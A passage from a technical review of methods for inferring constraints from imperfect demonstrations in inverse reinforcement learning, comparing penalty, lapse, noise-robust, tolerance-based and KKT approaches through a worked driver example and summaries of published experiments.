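A penalty equal to $\sigma$ gives a probability of 0.5, a penalty of about $1.4\,\sigma$ gives 0.6, and no penalty at all still gives 0.27. If we treat each of the driver's two routes as a single step and take the spread over those two steps, the penalty of 3.73 becomes a probability of about 0.95. The formula doesn't include the number of recordings. Thirty crossings in 200 trips would give the same penalty and therefore the same 0.95, although the Bayes factor would grow from 26.6 to about 266 nats. The conversion measures how large a penalty is compared with the other rewards, so it is useful for setting a threshold, but I would not read it as the learner's confidence.

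They tested the method on Scobee and Sastry's 9-by-9 grids, where an ordinary move reduces the reward by 4, a diagonal move reduces it by about 5.7, and reaching the goal adds 10. On the original problem, with hard constraints and no randomness, the method inferred fewer false constraints than Scobee and Sastry's when demonstrations were scarce and about as many when they were plentiful, provided that only features with a probability of at least 0.6 counted as constraints. The harder test used random grids with six forbidden cells, a penalty of 50 for each violation, and a 10% chance that any move would be replaced by a random one. False positives and false negatives both fell steeply as the demonstration sets grew, up to 100 demonstrations each, and at the best threshold the method almost never added a constraint that wasn't there.

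The demonstrations on these grids do include violations, but mostly of one kind. At a penalty of 50 and a cost of 4 per move, a deliberate violation is worthwhile only if it saves more than twelve moves, which is rare on a board of that size. Nearly all the violations should therefore come from failed moves, and the method is given the failure rate. The result is good evidence that the method can account for accidental violations, but much weaker evidence that it can handle demonstrators who choose badly.

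If a constraint is only a penalty, it may not need its own inference method. *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) asks whether a learner could avoid the three nested optimisation problems that ICRL usually involves by building the constraint into the reward and running an ordinary reward-inference algorithm.

### The feasibility score is a penalty too

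Anwar and colleagues set out to learn hard constraints, and their feasibility score $\zeta$ looks like a softened yes-or-no test. In their likelihood, the probability of a trajectory is proportional to $e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\zeta(\tau)$, where $\zeta(\tau)$ is the product of the scores along the way. Since $\zeta=e^{\ln\zeta}$, we can move the score into the exponent:

$$e^{\beta R(\tau)}\,\zeta(\tau)=\exp\Big(\beta\Big[R(\tau)-\sum_t \frac{-\ln\zeta(s_t,a_t)}{\beta}\Big]\Big).$$

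This is the Boltzmann model again, with a penalty of $w=-\ln\zeta/\beta$ on each step. With $\beta=1$ the penalty is $-\ln\zeta$, and Liu and colleagues define the cost of a trajectory as the sum of these terms. Scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 give penalties of 0.7, 2.3 and 4.6. Any gain above 4.6 therefore outweighs the penalty for a score of 0.01, even though that score looks like a near-total ban. Only a score of exactly zero is a hard constraint, and the network can't output exactly zero.

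The gradient shows where learning stops. For the driver, with $\beta=1$ and a single score $\zeta$ for crossing the strip, the average log-likelihood per trip is, apart from a constant,

$$0.15\,\ln\zeta-\ln\!\big(1+e^{2}\zeta\big).$$

Its derivative with respect to $\ln\zeta$ is

$$0.15-\frac{e^{2}\zeta}{1+e^{2}\zeta}=0.15-p,$$

where $p$ is again the policy's crossing rate. This is the same net push on the score as before, and it reaches zero at a score of 0.024, or a penalty of 3.73, the same number that Glazier and colleagues' update arrives at. More generally, if the network can adjust a region's score independently of the others, learning stops when the policy's expected number of visits to the region equals the demonstrators' average. Anwar and colleagues remark that a zero gradient requires the expert and the policy to match in this way. When the experts comply, matching them is what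 we want. When they don't, the policy can inherit their violation rate.

An operator who doesn't want the agent to inherit the driver's 15% crossing rate can make it choose the higher-value option more reliably than the driver did. With the learned penalty of 3.73 and $\beta$ set to 4, the agent would cross on about one trip in a thousand. But this only helps while the penalty exceeds the gain from crossing. If the short cut were worth 6 units on another journey, the agent would cross 91% of the time at $\beta=1$ and almost always at $\beta=4$.

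The algorithm that Anwar and colleagues run differs from this ideal in two ways. The term that pulls scores towards 1 adds a small upward push, so the balance falls at a crossing rate slightly above the demonstrators'. They also train the policy against a budget on the expected value of $1-\zeta(\tau)$ instead of the logarithmic penalty. With a budget of 0.01, a policy that crosses on 15% of trips corresponds to a score of about 0.93, which is too close to 1 to indicate a ban. These conclusions follow from the equations, but the experiments did not test them because the experts obeyed the constraint.

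The experiments do show how well the score carries over to new agents. Anwar and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot that was not allowed to go far backwards, although backwards was the easier direction. They then gave the learned constraint to a simple point-like robot with a different task and to a copy of the first robot with two legs disabled. Both new agents performed at expert level. For comparison, they added $\ln\zeta$ directly to the reward and trained $\zeta$ as a discriminator, a network that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the agent's. That version did equally well on the original task. After the transfer, its agents never broke the constraint but earned less reward than agents trained without a constraint, which suggests that it had forbidden too much. A penalty that reproduces the demonstrations can therefore still be wrong for other agents or tasks,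 even when every demonstrator complies.

### When mistakes do not shrink with their cost

Most work on the Boltzmann model assumes that $\beta$ is known. The original Bayesian method for inferring rewards, which Ramachandran and Amir published in 2007, uses one known value for every demonstration. The table above shows how much depends on that value.

Another weakness of the trajectory version of the model is that its results depend on how many routes the map distinguishes. Suppose a more detailed map splits the short route into ten nearly identical variants that all cross the strip. The driver and the road are the same, but each variant gets its own share of probability. The predicted probability that a driver who faces a ban will cross therefore rises from 5% to 33%, and the evidence from the same twenty trips rises from 26.6 to 63 nats.

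The most serious objection concerns the assumption that gives this view its name. Suppose the strip is a railway line, and the driver regards crossing it as costing 20 units instead of 5. According to the model, the driver should now cross about once in 66 million trips. But the driver who crossed three times in twenty was distracted and missed the turning, and a distracted driver doesn't weigh the cost of anything. With $w=20$, the same recordings give

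$$20\times 2.127-3\times 20\approx -17.5 \text{ nats},$$

or odds of nearly 40 million to 1 that the strip is *permitted*. Two crossings would still have favoured the ban, and the third reverses the conclusion. The more dangerous the violation, the fewer slips it takes to convince the learner that it was never a violation, because the model leaves no room for expensive accidents. A learner that also fits the penalty would escape this by lowering $w$ to 3.73, but it would then believe that the driver regards the railway as a minor nuisance.

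The assumption still has some merit. People slow down and pay attention when the stakes are high, and a driver who violates a constraint to save time is responding to costs and benefits as the model describes. The model fits deliberate violations and careless choices between similar options, but it fits badly when the demonstrator never made a choice.

### Lapses

A lapse-rate model describes that last case. On each trip, with probability $\varepsilon$, the driver forgets about the constraint and behaves as if it didn't exist. Otherwise the driver complies. A forbidden strip then has a crossing probability of

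$$P(\text{cross}\mid\text{forbidden})=\varepsilon\,\frac{e^{\beta\Delta}}{1+e^{\beta\Delta}} .$$

The formula no longer contains the penalty. With $\beta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.05$, the probability is 0.044, and the twenty trips give 26.4 nats in favour of "forbidden", nearly the same as under the penalty model with $w=5$. The railway line also gives 26.4 nats, because each crossing counts $\ln(1/\varepsilon)\approx 3$ nats against the ban however dangerous it was.

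The two models make different predictions when the gain from crossing changes. If the value of the short cut rises from 2 to 6 units, the penalty model with $w=5$ predicts crossings on 73% of trips, while the lapse model still predicts them on 5%. An agent built on the lapse model can also leave out the lapses and comply whatever the gain, because in that model they are not part of the driver's goal.

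However, the modeller has to limit the lapse rate $\varepsilon$ in advance, based on how forgetful a demonstrator can plausibly be. If $\varepsilon$ can be anything up to 1, "forbidden, but the driver always forgets" predicts the same behaviour as "permitted", so a strip that everyone crosses could still count as forbidden. The lapse model also doesn't fit a driver who crosses only on mornings when it is worthwhile. To cover that case, one can combine the two models by assuming that the driver follows the penalty model on attentive trips instead of complying perfectly.

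Glazier and colleagues use this kind of mixture to choose actions rather than to infer constraints. One of their agents draws each action from a weighted average of two policies' action probabilities, where one policy ignores the constraints and the other respects them. It took longer paths and broke more constraints than an agent based on a psychological theory of how attention moves between competing goals. However, the agent mixes the policies at every step, whereas a driver's lapse can last a whole trip.

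### Letting the reliability vary

Zheng, Liu and Ni (2014), in *Robust Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Behavior Noise*, keep the Boltzmann formula but drop the single $\beta$. Their concern is data in which most demonstrations are good and a few are badly wrong, as with taxi drivers who mostly take efficient routes while a few are new to the city or run up the fare. They give each demonstrated action its own reliability $\rho$ between 0 and 1:

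$$P(a\mid s,\rho)=\frac{e^{\rho\,Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\rho\,Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward to expect from taking action $a$ and acting optimally afterwards. At $\rho=0$ the action is random and tells the learner nothing about the reward.

The learner has to infer the reliabilities. Zheng and colleagues write $\rho=e^{-\gamma^2}$ and give $\gamma$ a Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and long tails. The peak makes most demonstrations almost fully reliable, and the tails allow a few to be almost worthless. The method then alternates between estimating how reliable each demonstration is, given the current reward estimate, and re-estimating the reward with less weight on the doubtful demonstrations.

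In simulated grid worlds, they generated 10% of the trajectories with reliabilities averaging 0.1 and the rest with reliabilities averaging 0.9. Their method recovered the rewards more accurately than the standard Bayesian method with a fixed reliability, and it identified the unreliable trajectories better. It also beat a version with a Gaussian prior, whose short tails prevent the learner from disregarding an outlier completely. The simulation favours the method somewhat, because the noise came from the same formula that the learner assumes.

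Zheng and colleagues also tested their method on real data, using over 3,000 taxi trips on about 500 road segments in Shenzhen. A tenth of the training trips were either detours that people had labelled or trips without a passenger. The method predicted held-out trips with passengers better than the two alternatives did, and it was also better at detecting the empty taxis. But a driver with an empty taxi is looking for a passenger, which isn't a mistake. The method is right to set those trips aside when the aim is to learn how drivers carry passengers, but it can't tell a different purpose from an error.

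Zheng and colleagues learn rewards rather than constraints, but Bajgar and colleagues point out that a Bayesian method can use a different model of the expert by changing the likelihood, and they name sparse noise as one option. To apply sparse noise to the railway line, suppose that the driver's reliability is 0 on one trip in ten and 1 on the others. On the unreliable trips the driver crosses half the time, so the probability of a crossing never falls below 5%, however large the penalty. With $w=20$, the twenty trips now give 22 nats in favour of "forbidden", whereas the fixed $\beta$ gave 17.5 nats against it.

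The drawback is that this approach assumes bad demonstrations are rare. On an empty road with a low speed limit, most drivers may be speeding, and the learner would then treat the few who keep to the limit as anomalies.

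## The view that demonstrators are near-optimal within a tolerance

The penalty and lapse models both need some measure of how often a demonstrator goes wrong, whether from $\beta$, $\varepsilon$ or a prior on reliability. Many robotics researchers instead assume bounded suboptimality, which means that each demonstration costs at most a stated margin more than the best one possible. They make no assumption about how often demonstrations fall short of the best. Cost here is what the demonstrator tries to minimize, such as distance, time or effort. It is reward with the sign reversed, and it is separate from the constraint costs that add up violations.

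In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), Chou, Berenson and Ozay aim to learn hard constraints because an autonomous car must avoid collisions entirely rather than weigh them against other costs.

### Cheaper routes that nobody takes

If a demonstration is the most efficient route that obeys every rule, any more efficient route between the same two points must break a rule. If that route obeys all the rules the learner knows, such as the vehicle's dynamics and control limits, it must break one the learner doesn't know. Zhang and colleagues use the same argument to generate examples of forbidden behaviour from altered runs.

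Chou and colleagues turn this argument into a procedure:

1. Divide the space into cells, each of which is either permitted or forbidden.
2. For each demonstration, generate many cheaper routes that obey the known rules. The sampler starts from one such route, picks a random direction in which to change it, changes it by a random amount that keeps it cheaper and feasible, and repeats.
3. Require every cell on a demonstrated route to be permitted, and at least one cell on every cheaper route to be forbidden.
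4. Use an integer program, an optimisation over whole-number variables, to find a set of forbidden cells that meets all these requirements.

A route through fifty cells with a higher reward than the demonstration shows only that at least one of the fifty is forbidden. The method learns more when it changes a small part of a demonstration and keeps the rest, because if the better route differs from the demonstration at only one cell, that cell must be forbidden.

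A 5-by-5 grid has more than 33 million possible sets of forbidden cells. When the true forbidden region is U-shaped, four demonstrations leave 256 of these sets if the learner only marks the demonstrated cells as permitted, and 3 if it also uses lower-cost routes than the demonstrated ones. More demonstrations could not separate the last three, because no task on this grid has a lower-cost route that passes through just one of the two cells still in doubt.

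The researchers also prove that, in discrete time, the method can identify with certainty only those forbidden states that lie in an outer shell of the forbidden region, no thicker than the distance the system can cover in one time step. A route to any deeper state must first pass through other forbidden states, and the method can't determine which state made the route unacceptable.

### What a tolerance gives up

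If the demonstrator is not quite optimal, a cheaper route may be one that the demonstrator simply missed. Chou and colleagues therefore assume that the cost $c(\hat\xi)$ of a demonstration $\hat\xi$ satisfies

$$c(\xi^*)\le c(\hat\xi)\le(1+\delta)\,c(\xi^*),$$

where $\xi^*$ is the best permitted route and $\delta$ is the tolerance. With a tolerance of 20%, a demonstration that costs 12 shows that the best permitted route costs at least $12/1.2=10$. Only routes cheaper than 10 must break a rule. Those that cost between 10 and 12 may be fine.

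In the example of the driver and the marked strip, the conclusion depends on the tolerance. Suppose the long route costs 12 and the short one 10, which keeps the difference of 2. With a tolerance of 10%, every route that costs less than 10.9 must break a rule. That includes the short route, so the strip is forbidden. With a tolerance of 20%, the threshold falls to 10, so the short route is no longer below it and the seventeen long trips provide no evidence about the strip. More long trips would not help, since each imposes the same requirement. In the penalty model, by contrast, every long trip added about 2 nats of evidence.

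Because the tolerance is a percentage, its effect also depends on how much of the journey the recording covers. If both routes share another 48 units of road, their totals rise to 60 and 58, and a tolerance of only 4% makes the long trips uninformative. Replacing only a short stretch of the route doesn't avoid the problem. In the original example, a single clumsy turn could account for the whole excess of 2, so an alternative that saves 2 units or less proves nothing.

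The three crossings have a different effect, because Chou and colleagues define a demonstration as a route that satisfies all the constraints and whose cost is within the tolerance. The tolerance applies only to cost, so each crossing marks the strip as permitted. With a tolerance of 20%, nothing contradicts this, and the learner concludes that the strip is open. With a tolerance of 10%, the long trips require the strip to be forbidden, which contradicts the crossings, so the integer program has no solution. This failure is at least a warning that something is wrong with the data or the tolerance, whereas Scobee and Sastry's method gives no such warning on the same twenty trips.

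Discarding all routes above the threshold can leave very little to learn from, so Chou and colleagues offer a second option, which gives each route that costs less than the demonstration a probability of being forbidden. They tested it on demonstrations from people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. If a demonstration cost $c$, they treated any route below $0.9c$ as certainly forbidden. Between $0.9c$ and $c$, the probability fell steadily from 1 to 0, so a route that cost $0.95c$ had an even chance of being forbidden. These probabilities apply only to routes the learner generates, so the cells on a demonstrated route still have zero probability of being forbidden.

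*Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019) applies the same argument to forbidden regions described by parameters, such as the position and size of a box, rather than by a grid of cells. This makes high-dimensional spaces more manageable, but the method still infers the forbidden regions from safe, optimal demonstrations.

### The conditions for a local optimum

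In the argument from better routes, the learner compares a demonstration with every possible alternative. If a driver always passes a tree on the left, although passing on the right would be much shorter, the learner would conclude that something blocks the right. A weaker assumption is that the demonstration is locally optimal, meaning that no small change could improve it without breaking a rule. The driver can satisfy this assumption even if nothing blocks the right.

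The Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions express local optimality as equations and inequalities. Suppose the demonstrator minimises a cost $c(x)$ subject to $g_\theta(x)\le 0$, where $x$ is the trajectory, $g_\theta$ describes the unknown constraint and $\theta$ stands for its parameters, such as the position of a wall. Under standard regularity assumptions, every local optimum has a number $\lambda$, its Lagrange multiplier, that satisfies four conditions together with $x$:

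1. Primal feasibility, $g_\theta(x)\le 0$. The trajectory obeys the constraint.
2. Dual feasibility, $\lambda\ge 0$. The constraint can push the trajectory away from the forbidden region but can't pull it in.
3. Complementary slackness, $\lambda\, g_\theta(x)=0$. The constraint pushes only if the trajectory touches its boundary.
4. Stationarity, $\nabla c(x)+\lambda\nabla g_\theta(x)=0$. The pull towards a lower cost and the push from the constraint cancel out.

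A robot planning a movement is given $\theta$ and has to find $x$ and $\lambda$, while a learner watching the robot has $x$ from the recording and has to find $\theta$ and $\lambda$. In a real problem, $\lambda$ includes a multiplier for every constraint at every time step, including known constraints such as the dynamics. KKT methods for random dynamics also have to account for outcomes that the demonstrator didn't choose.

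Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, search for constraint parameters and multipliers that satisfy these conditions for all the demonstrations at once. For some kinds of constraint, such as a union of boxes, they can write the search as a mixed-integer linear program, which is a linear program where some variables must be whole numbers. The same search also finds any unknown parameters of the cost function.

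Demonstrations are often consistent with more than one constraint. If a robot's goal is at position 1 on a line and it stops there, the limit on its position could be anywhere at or beyond 1, and the constraint's multiplier is zero in each case. *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations* (2020) therefore keeps the whole set of constraint parameters consistent with the KKT conditions and uses it to build a belief about the constraint.

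People rarely satisfy equations exactly, and a single imprecise demonstration can leave the search with no solution. For this case, Chou, Ozay and Berenson relax two of the four conditions. Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, restate the relaxed problem in a form that, for a single unknown constraint, amounts to

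$$\min_{\theta,\lambda}\ \sum_{j}\Big(\lVert \text{stat}_j\rVert_1+\lVert \text{comp}_j\rVert_1\Big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad g_\theta(x_j)\le 0,\ \ \lambda_j\ge 0 .$$

Here $\text{stat}_j$ is the left-hand side of the stationarity condition for demonstration $j$, $\text{comp}_j$ is the left-hand side of complementary slackness, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of absolute values. Both would be zero for a perfect demonstration, and the relaxed problem penalises any departure from zero. This penalty measures how badly the learner's explanation fits and is unrelated to the penalty $w$ that a demonstrator attaches to a violation. Primal and dual feasibility remain strict requirements, so every recorded point must still lie in the permitted region, even when the demonstration is suboptimal.

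### One limit and three demonstrations

A problem with one dimension shows what this does to violations. A demonstrator wants to reach position 3 on a line, and the cost is $(x-3)^2$. An unknown limit $\theta$ requires $x\le\theta$. Here $g_\theta(x)=x-\theta$, and the stationarity condition is

$$2(x-3)+\lambda=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=2(3-x).$$

If the demonstrator stops at 2.0, the multiplier is 2. Because the multiplier isn't zero, complementary slackness requires $x=\theta$, so one perfect demonstration is enough to show that the limit is 2.0.

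Now suppose there are three demonstrations, at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.3. Their multipliers are 2.2, 2.0 and 1.4. Because none of these is zero, the exact conditions require the limit to be at all three points at once, so they have no solution.

To relax the problem, keep stationarity exact and penalise the absolute value of the slackness term. The learner then chooses $\theta$ to minimise

$$2.2\,|1.9-\theta|+2.0\,|2.0-\theta|+1.4\,|2.3-\theta| .$$

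Primal feasibility still requires all three demonstrations to be permitted, so $\theta\ge 2.3$. The sum increases as $\theta$ rises above 2.3, so the answer is $\theta=2.3$, where the sum is 1.48. Relaxing stationarity as well, as Chou, Ozay and Berenson do, gives the same answer, because in this example the sum is smallest when stationarity holds exactly.

The learner takes its limit from the worst violator, who reached 2.3. If the true limit is 2.0, the learner wrongly permits everything between 2.0 and 2.3, and a robot that minimises cost will go to 2.3 every time. A thousand more demonstrations at 2.0 would not change the inferred limit. Relaxing optimality alone doesn't handle violations, because it allows for the demonstrators at 1.9 and 2.0 having stopped too early but not for the one at 2.3 having gone too far.

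If the learner drops the feasibility requirement and minimises the same sum, the estimate is $\theta=2.0$, a weighted median of the three positions, with a total of 0.64. This estimate can move if violations become common. For example, it would be 2.3 with demonstrations at 1.9, 2.3 and 2.3.

An explicit tolerance can also expose the problem. If the limit is at 2.3, the best possible cost is $0.7^2=0.49$. The demonstration at 1.9 costs 1.21, which is 147% above the best, and the one at 2.0 is 104% above it. If the limit is at 2.0, the demonstration at 1.9 is only 21% above the best, but the one at 2.3 violates the constraint. If these demonstrators are known to normally stay within 25% of the optimum, a learner can use that tolerance to detect that no limit fits all three demonstrations. The relaxed KKT problem misses this contradiction because it puts no upper bound on suboptimality. It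 returns 2.3 and treats the other two demonstrations as highly suboptimal.

A demonstrator who is too careful causes the opposite error. If the limit is 2.0 but the demonstrator always stops at 1.8, the demonstrations satisfy the exact conditions for a limit at 1.8, and the learner wrongly forbids the range between 1.8 and 2.0. Chou, Ozay and Berenson guarantee that the method correctly certifies regions as safe or unsafe when demonstrations are locally optimal, but they don't extend this guarantee to suboptimal demonstrations.

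### How the KKT methods have performed

The method of Chou, Ozay and Berenson works well when the forbidden region has a simple shape, such as a pair of boxes, but much less well for more complicated shapes. In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) replace the boxes with a Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that also estimates its own uncertainty. At each time step, they check whether the stationarity condition can hold without any contribution from the unknown constraint. If it can't, the demonstrator must have been touching the constraint's boundary at that point. The same equations often give the direction the boundary faces, and they fit the Gaussian process to these points and directions.

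The comparison used demonstrations produced by a numerical optimiser. For a tree-like obstacle in the path of a quadrotor (a helicopter with four rotors), the 2020 method, given six boxes and up to two hours, wrongly marked 14.9% of states as safe, compared with 0.6% for the new method. For a robot arm with three links, the rates were 17.2% and 1.4%. When the true obstacle consisted of two boxes and the 2020 method had that information, it made no errors, while the new method wrongly marked 3.2% of states as safe.

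These results depend on locally optimal demonstrations. If a person's hand wobbles for no reason, the stationarity condition fails there too, and the test treats the wobble as contact with an unknown constraint. In the one-dimensional example, the demonstrators at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.3 all fail to reach their goal, so the test would place each exactly on the boundary. Chou and colleagues avoid both difficulties by assuming that demonstrations are safe and locally optimal.

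*Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* studies a simpler class of problems, with linear dynamics, quadratic cost and straight constraint boundaries, and tests its method on imperfect data. Like the 2020 relaxation, Papadimitriou and Li's method minimises violations of stationarity and slackness while strictly enforcing both feasibility conditions, but it sums the squares of the violations instead of their absolute values. Finding the boundary is a least-squares problem when the multipliers are fixed, and so is finding the multipliers when the boundary is fixed. The algorithm alternates between these two problems, which avoids the slower mixed-integer program. It adds one boundary at a time until the fit stops improving much.

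Papadimitriou and Li tested their method on a navigation task in which a simulated system tries to follow a path while staying within two boundaries. They used between one and ten demonstrations, with and without noise in the recorded positions, and repeated each test ten times. More demonstrations gave more accurate boundaries, with or without noise. With a single noisy demonstration, at least one of the ten runs got one of the boundaries wrong. They also ran the method of Chou, Ozay and Berenson on ten demonstrations. That method identified only rectangles around the recorded paths as safe, while Papadimitriou and Li's identified most of the safe area. Both methods wrongly marked about the same amount of the forbidden area as safe.

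The noise in this test probably produced some apparent violations, because when a system is touching a boundary, an error in its recorded position puts it on the wrong side about half the time. The strict feasibility condition then moves the inferred boundary outwards to include those points. This does little harm when the errors are small and the recordings are few, but it gets worse with more data because the largest error grows. In the one-dimensional example, if every demonstrator stops exactly at 2.0 and the position errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, the inferred limit is too high by an average of 0.15 with ten recordings and 0.25 with a hundred.

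Papadimitriou and Li also tested suboptimal demonstrations with a simulated robot gripper. They planned optimal trajectories with a simple model of the robot, then had a controller steer the simulated robot close to the planned points. The actual movements were no longer optimal, but the method still recovered the two boundaries well, even from one demonstration. The actual movements did violate the KKT conditions more than the planned ones. The imperfection was mild, since the gripper always stayed close to an optimal path.

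### Rules about the order of steps

A tolerance is harder to define when the constraint concerns the order of events. Chou and colleagues consider a robot that has to fill a cup, then pick it up, then deliver it without spilling. They describe such multi-stage tasks in linear temporal logic, a notation for rules that contain words like "always", "eventually" and "until". The learner may not know the regions a formula refers to (where the cup is, for example) or the logical structure that connects them.

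The learner only receives successful demonstrations, because asking someone to spill drinks or hit obstacles on purpose could be unsafe. The demonstrations must satisfy the formula but may be suboptimal. The method finds the regions using the relaxed KKT problem, adapted to several regions. It finds the formula's structure by proposing formulas and looking for counterexamples.

Learning the regions and learning the logical structure of the formula require different assumptions about the demonstrator. The regions can be learned if the small movements are locally optimal and the overall plan satisfies the formula, even if it is inefficient. Learning the logical structure also requires the plan to be optimal to some degree. Suppose a person visits the sink before the fridge, although the reverse order would be shorter. If people always choose the best permitted plan, the rule must require the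 sink first. But if they choose any plan that works, the order may be a habit, and the learner can't infer a rule from it. Tolerating inefficient plans therefore removes much more evidence about the rules of the task than tolerating imprecise movements does.

Chou and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, their method finds the shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations, if one exists. But a formula is consistent only if every demonstration satisfies it, so a single mistake can remove a rule, just as one crossing removes the ban on the marked strip. If nine people fill the cup before picking it up and a tenth picks it up first by mistake, no consistent formula can require filling it first.

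### Relaxing feasibility as well

*Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (Rickenbach, Lahr and Zeilinger, 2025) relaxes primal feasibility, but it assumes the constraints are known and estimates the objective, meaning how much weight the demonstrator gives to goals such as reaching a target or saving effort. It also explains clearly why noise is such a problem for KKT methods.

Complementary slackness sets the multiplier to zero for any constraint that the trajectory doesn't touch. With continuous measurement noise, the probability that a recorded point lies exactly on a boundary is zero, so every multiplier becomes zero and the learner behaves as if there were no constraints. For the demonstrations at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.3, with a known limit of 2.0 and an unknown goal, the estimated goal is their average, about 2.07, but the demonstrator was trying to get to 3. No method could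 recover the 3 from these positions alone, because any goal beyond 2.0 leads to the same stop, but the learner shouldn't conclude that the demonstrator wanted to be at 2.07.

Rickenbach and colleagues replace each constraint with a penalty on the amount by which a trajectory exceeds it. The penalty is exact, meaning that the constrained optimum is also an optimum of the penalised problem when the penalty's weight is at least as large as the constraint's largest multiplier. They prove that, with perfect demonstrations, this formulation gives the same estimate of the objective as the KKT conditions.

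With noisy demonstrations, they use the average excess that the noise would produce. If the demonstrations' average position is $m$ beyond the limit (negative if it is inside) and the noise towards the limit has standard deviation $\sigma$, this is

$$\sigma\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right)+m\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. In the stationarity condition, the constraint then has a weight of $\Phi(m/\sigma)$. The weight is 0.5 at the limit, 0.84 one standard deviation beyond it and 0.16 one standard deviation inside it. The sharp division between touching and not touching becomes a gradual one, and the measured noise determines how gradual it is.

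The tests used three simulated systems, with ten noisy demonstrations per run. For a simple model of a vehicle, the true weights in the objective ranged from 3 to 10. At the middle of the three noise levels, the usual KKT method had an average error of 373, which makes its estimates useless. A simple fix, which treats any point recorded beyond the limit as lying exactly on it, reduced the error to 3.2, and the new method reduced it to 0.25. At the highest noise level, the errors were 435 for the usual method, 67 for the simple fix and 0.64 for the new method. The simple fix can't correct points that noise has moved inside the limit. However, it did slightly better than the new method on a mass attached to a spring.

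This success depends on knowing where the limit is. If the limit is unknown, the learner can explain a recorded point beyond it by moving the limit, unless something in the objective prevents this. The one-dimensional example shows how this could work. Suppose the learner's objective includes a penalty of $\kappa$ for each unit by which a demonstration exceeds the inferred limit. For the demonstrations at 1.9, 2.0 and 2.3, the inferred limit stays at 2.0 as long as $\kappa$ is below 2.8. Above 2.8, it jumps to 2.3, and the penalty has the same effect as the strict feasibility condition.

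Unlike the strict condition, the charge allows careful demonstrations to outweigh violations. With seventeen demonstrations at 2.0 and three at 2.3, the limit stays at 2.0 for any $\kappa$ up to about 9.9. But the designer still has to choose $\kappa$, which sets how readily the learner treats a recording as a violation instead of treating the others as inefficient. The designer can't derive $\kappa$ from the tolerance $\delta$, because $\delta$ limits the cost of a permitted trajectory and doesn't measure how often, or how far, demonstrators break the rule.

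## The view that randomness and ignorance must be modelled separately

In most of the methods so far, the designer picks one number, such as the inverse temperature $\beta$, the lapse rate $\varepsilon$ or the tolerance $\delta$, to account for every way a demonstration can go wrong. Researchers who study random environments object that this mixes problems with different remedies. The remedy for aleatoric uncertainty, such as that caused by ice on the road, is to leave extra room. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too few recordings, so the remedy is to record more trips or to treat the inferred constraints with caution until someone does.

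### What a score of 0.5 can mean

Suppose a learner trains two copies of its constraint network and averages their feasibility scores for an action. If the average is 0.5, both copies could have given 0.5, or one could have given 0.01 and the other 0.99. The average is the same in both cases, even though in the second the copies disagree and more data could show which is right.

Xu and Liu (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Constraint Inference in Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measure the disagreement with a quantity called mutual information. It is built from entropy, $H(p)=-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)$, which is zero when an outcome is certain and 0.693 nats when it is a coin toss. For $M$ copies with scores $p_1,\dots,p_M$ and average $\bar p$, the mutual information is

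$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{H(p_1)+\dots+H(p_M)}{M}.$$

| Scores of the two copies | Entropy of the average | Average entropy of the copies | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The mutual information is the part of the uncertainty that would disappear if we knew which copy to believe. When both copies give a probability of 0.5, it is zero, and all the uncertainty counts as randomness.

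That is an odd way to describe a rule, since the marked strip is either forbidden or allowed. But the network learns from labels, and an action gets contradictory labels when both the demonstrator and the learner's own policy take it. More recordings of the same kind only add more contradictory labels.

The same calculation can separate a driver's unreliability from the learner's ignorance of the rule, if the learner has a model of the driver's mistakes. With $\beta=1$, a gain of 2 and a penalty of 5, the driver crosses with probability 0.881 if the strip is permitted and 0.047 if it is forbidden. If both are equally likely beforehand, the outcome of the next trip has an entropy of 0.69 nats, of which 0.41 come from not knowing the rule. After the twenty recorded trips, the evidence for a ban is so strong that almost none of the 0.41 remains. About 0.19 nats are left, because even a driver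 who faces a ban crosses about once in 21 trips. The methods that take this view apply the distinction to the road and to the network's own scores rather than to the driver's mistakes.

### Separating luck from choice

Ice affects the inference even if nobody ends up on the strip. Scobee and Sastry's likelihood gives more weight to trajectories that earn more reward, which makes sense if the driver fully controls the car, but on an icy road a high-reward trajectory is partly luck.

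Suppose a mountain road earns a driver 4 units if the tyres grip and loses 4 if they slip, each with probability 0.5, while a valley road always earns 1. The simplest way to extend the likelihood to random outcomes is to multiply each trajectory's weight by the probability of its outcome. With $\beta=1$, the mountain road gets a weight of $0.5e^{4}+0.5e^{-4}\approx 27.3$ and the valley road gets $e\approx 2.7$, so the model predicts that the driver takes the mountain road on 91% of trips. This can't be right, since the mountain road earns nothing on average. The error arises because the model treats whether the tyres grip as the driver's choice rather than as chance.

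McPherson and colleagues avoid this with maximum causal entropy, which conditions each choice only on what the demonstrator could have known at the time. In their model, the driver compares average outcomes, 0 for the mountain road and 1 for the valley road, and takes the mountain road on 27% of trips. The correction matters because the learner infers bans from what demonstrators avoid. If the driver takes the valley road on all five trips, the uncorrected model gives 12 nats of evidence that the mountain road is forbidden, while the causal model gives only 1.6.

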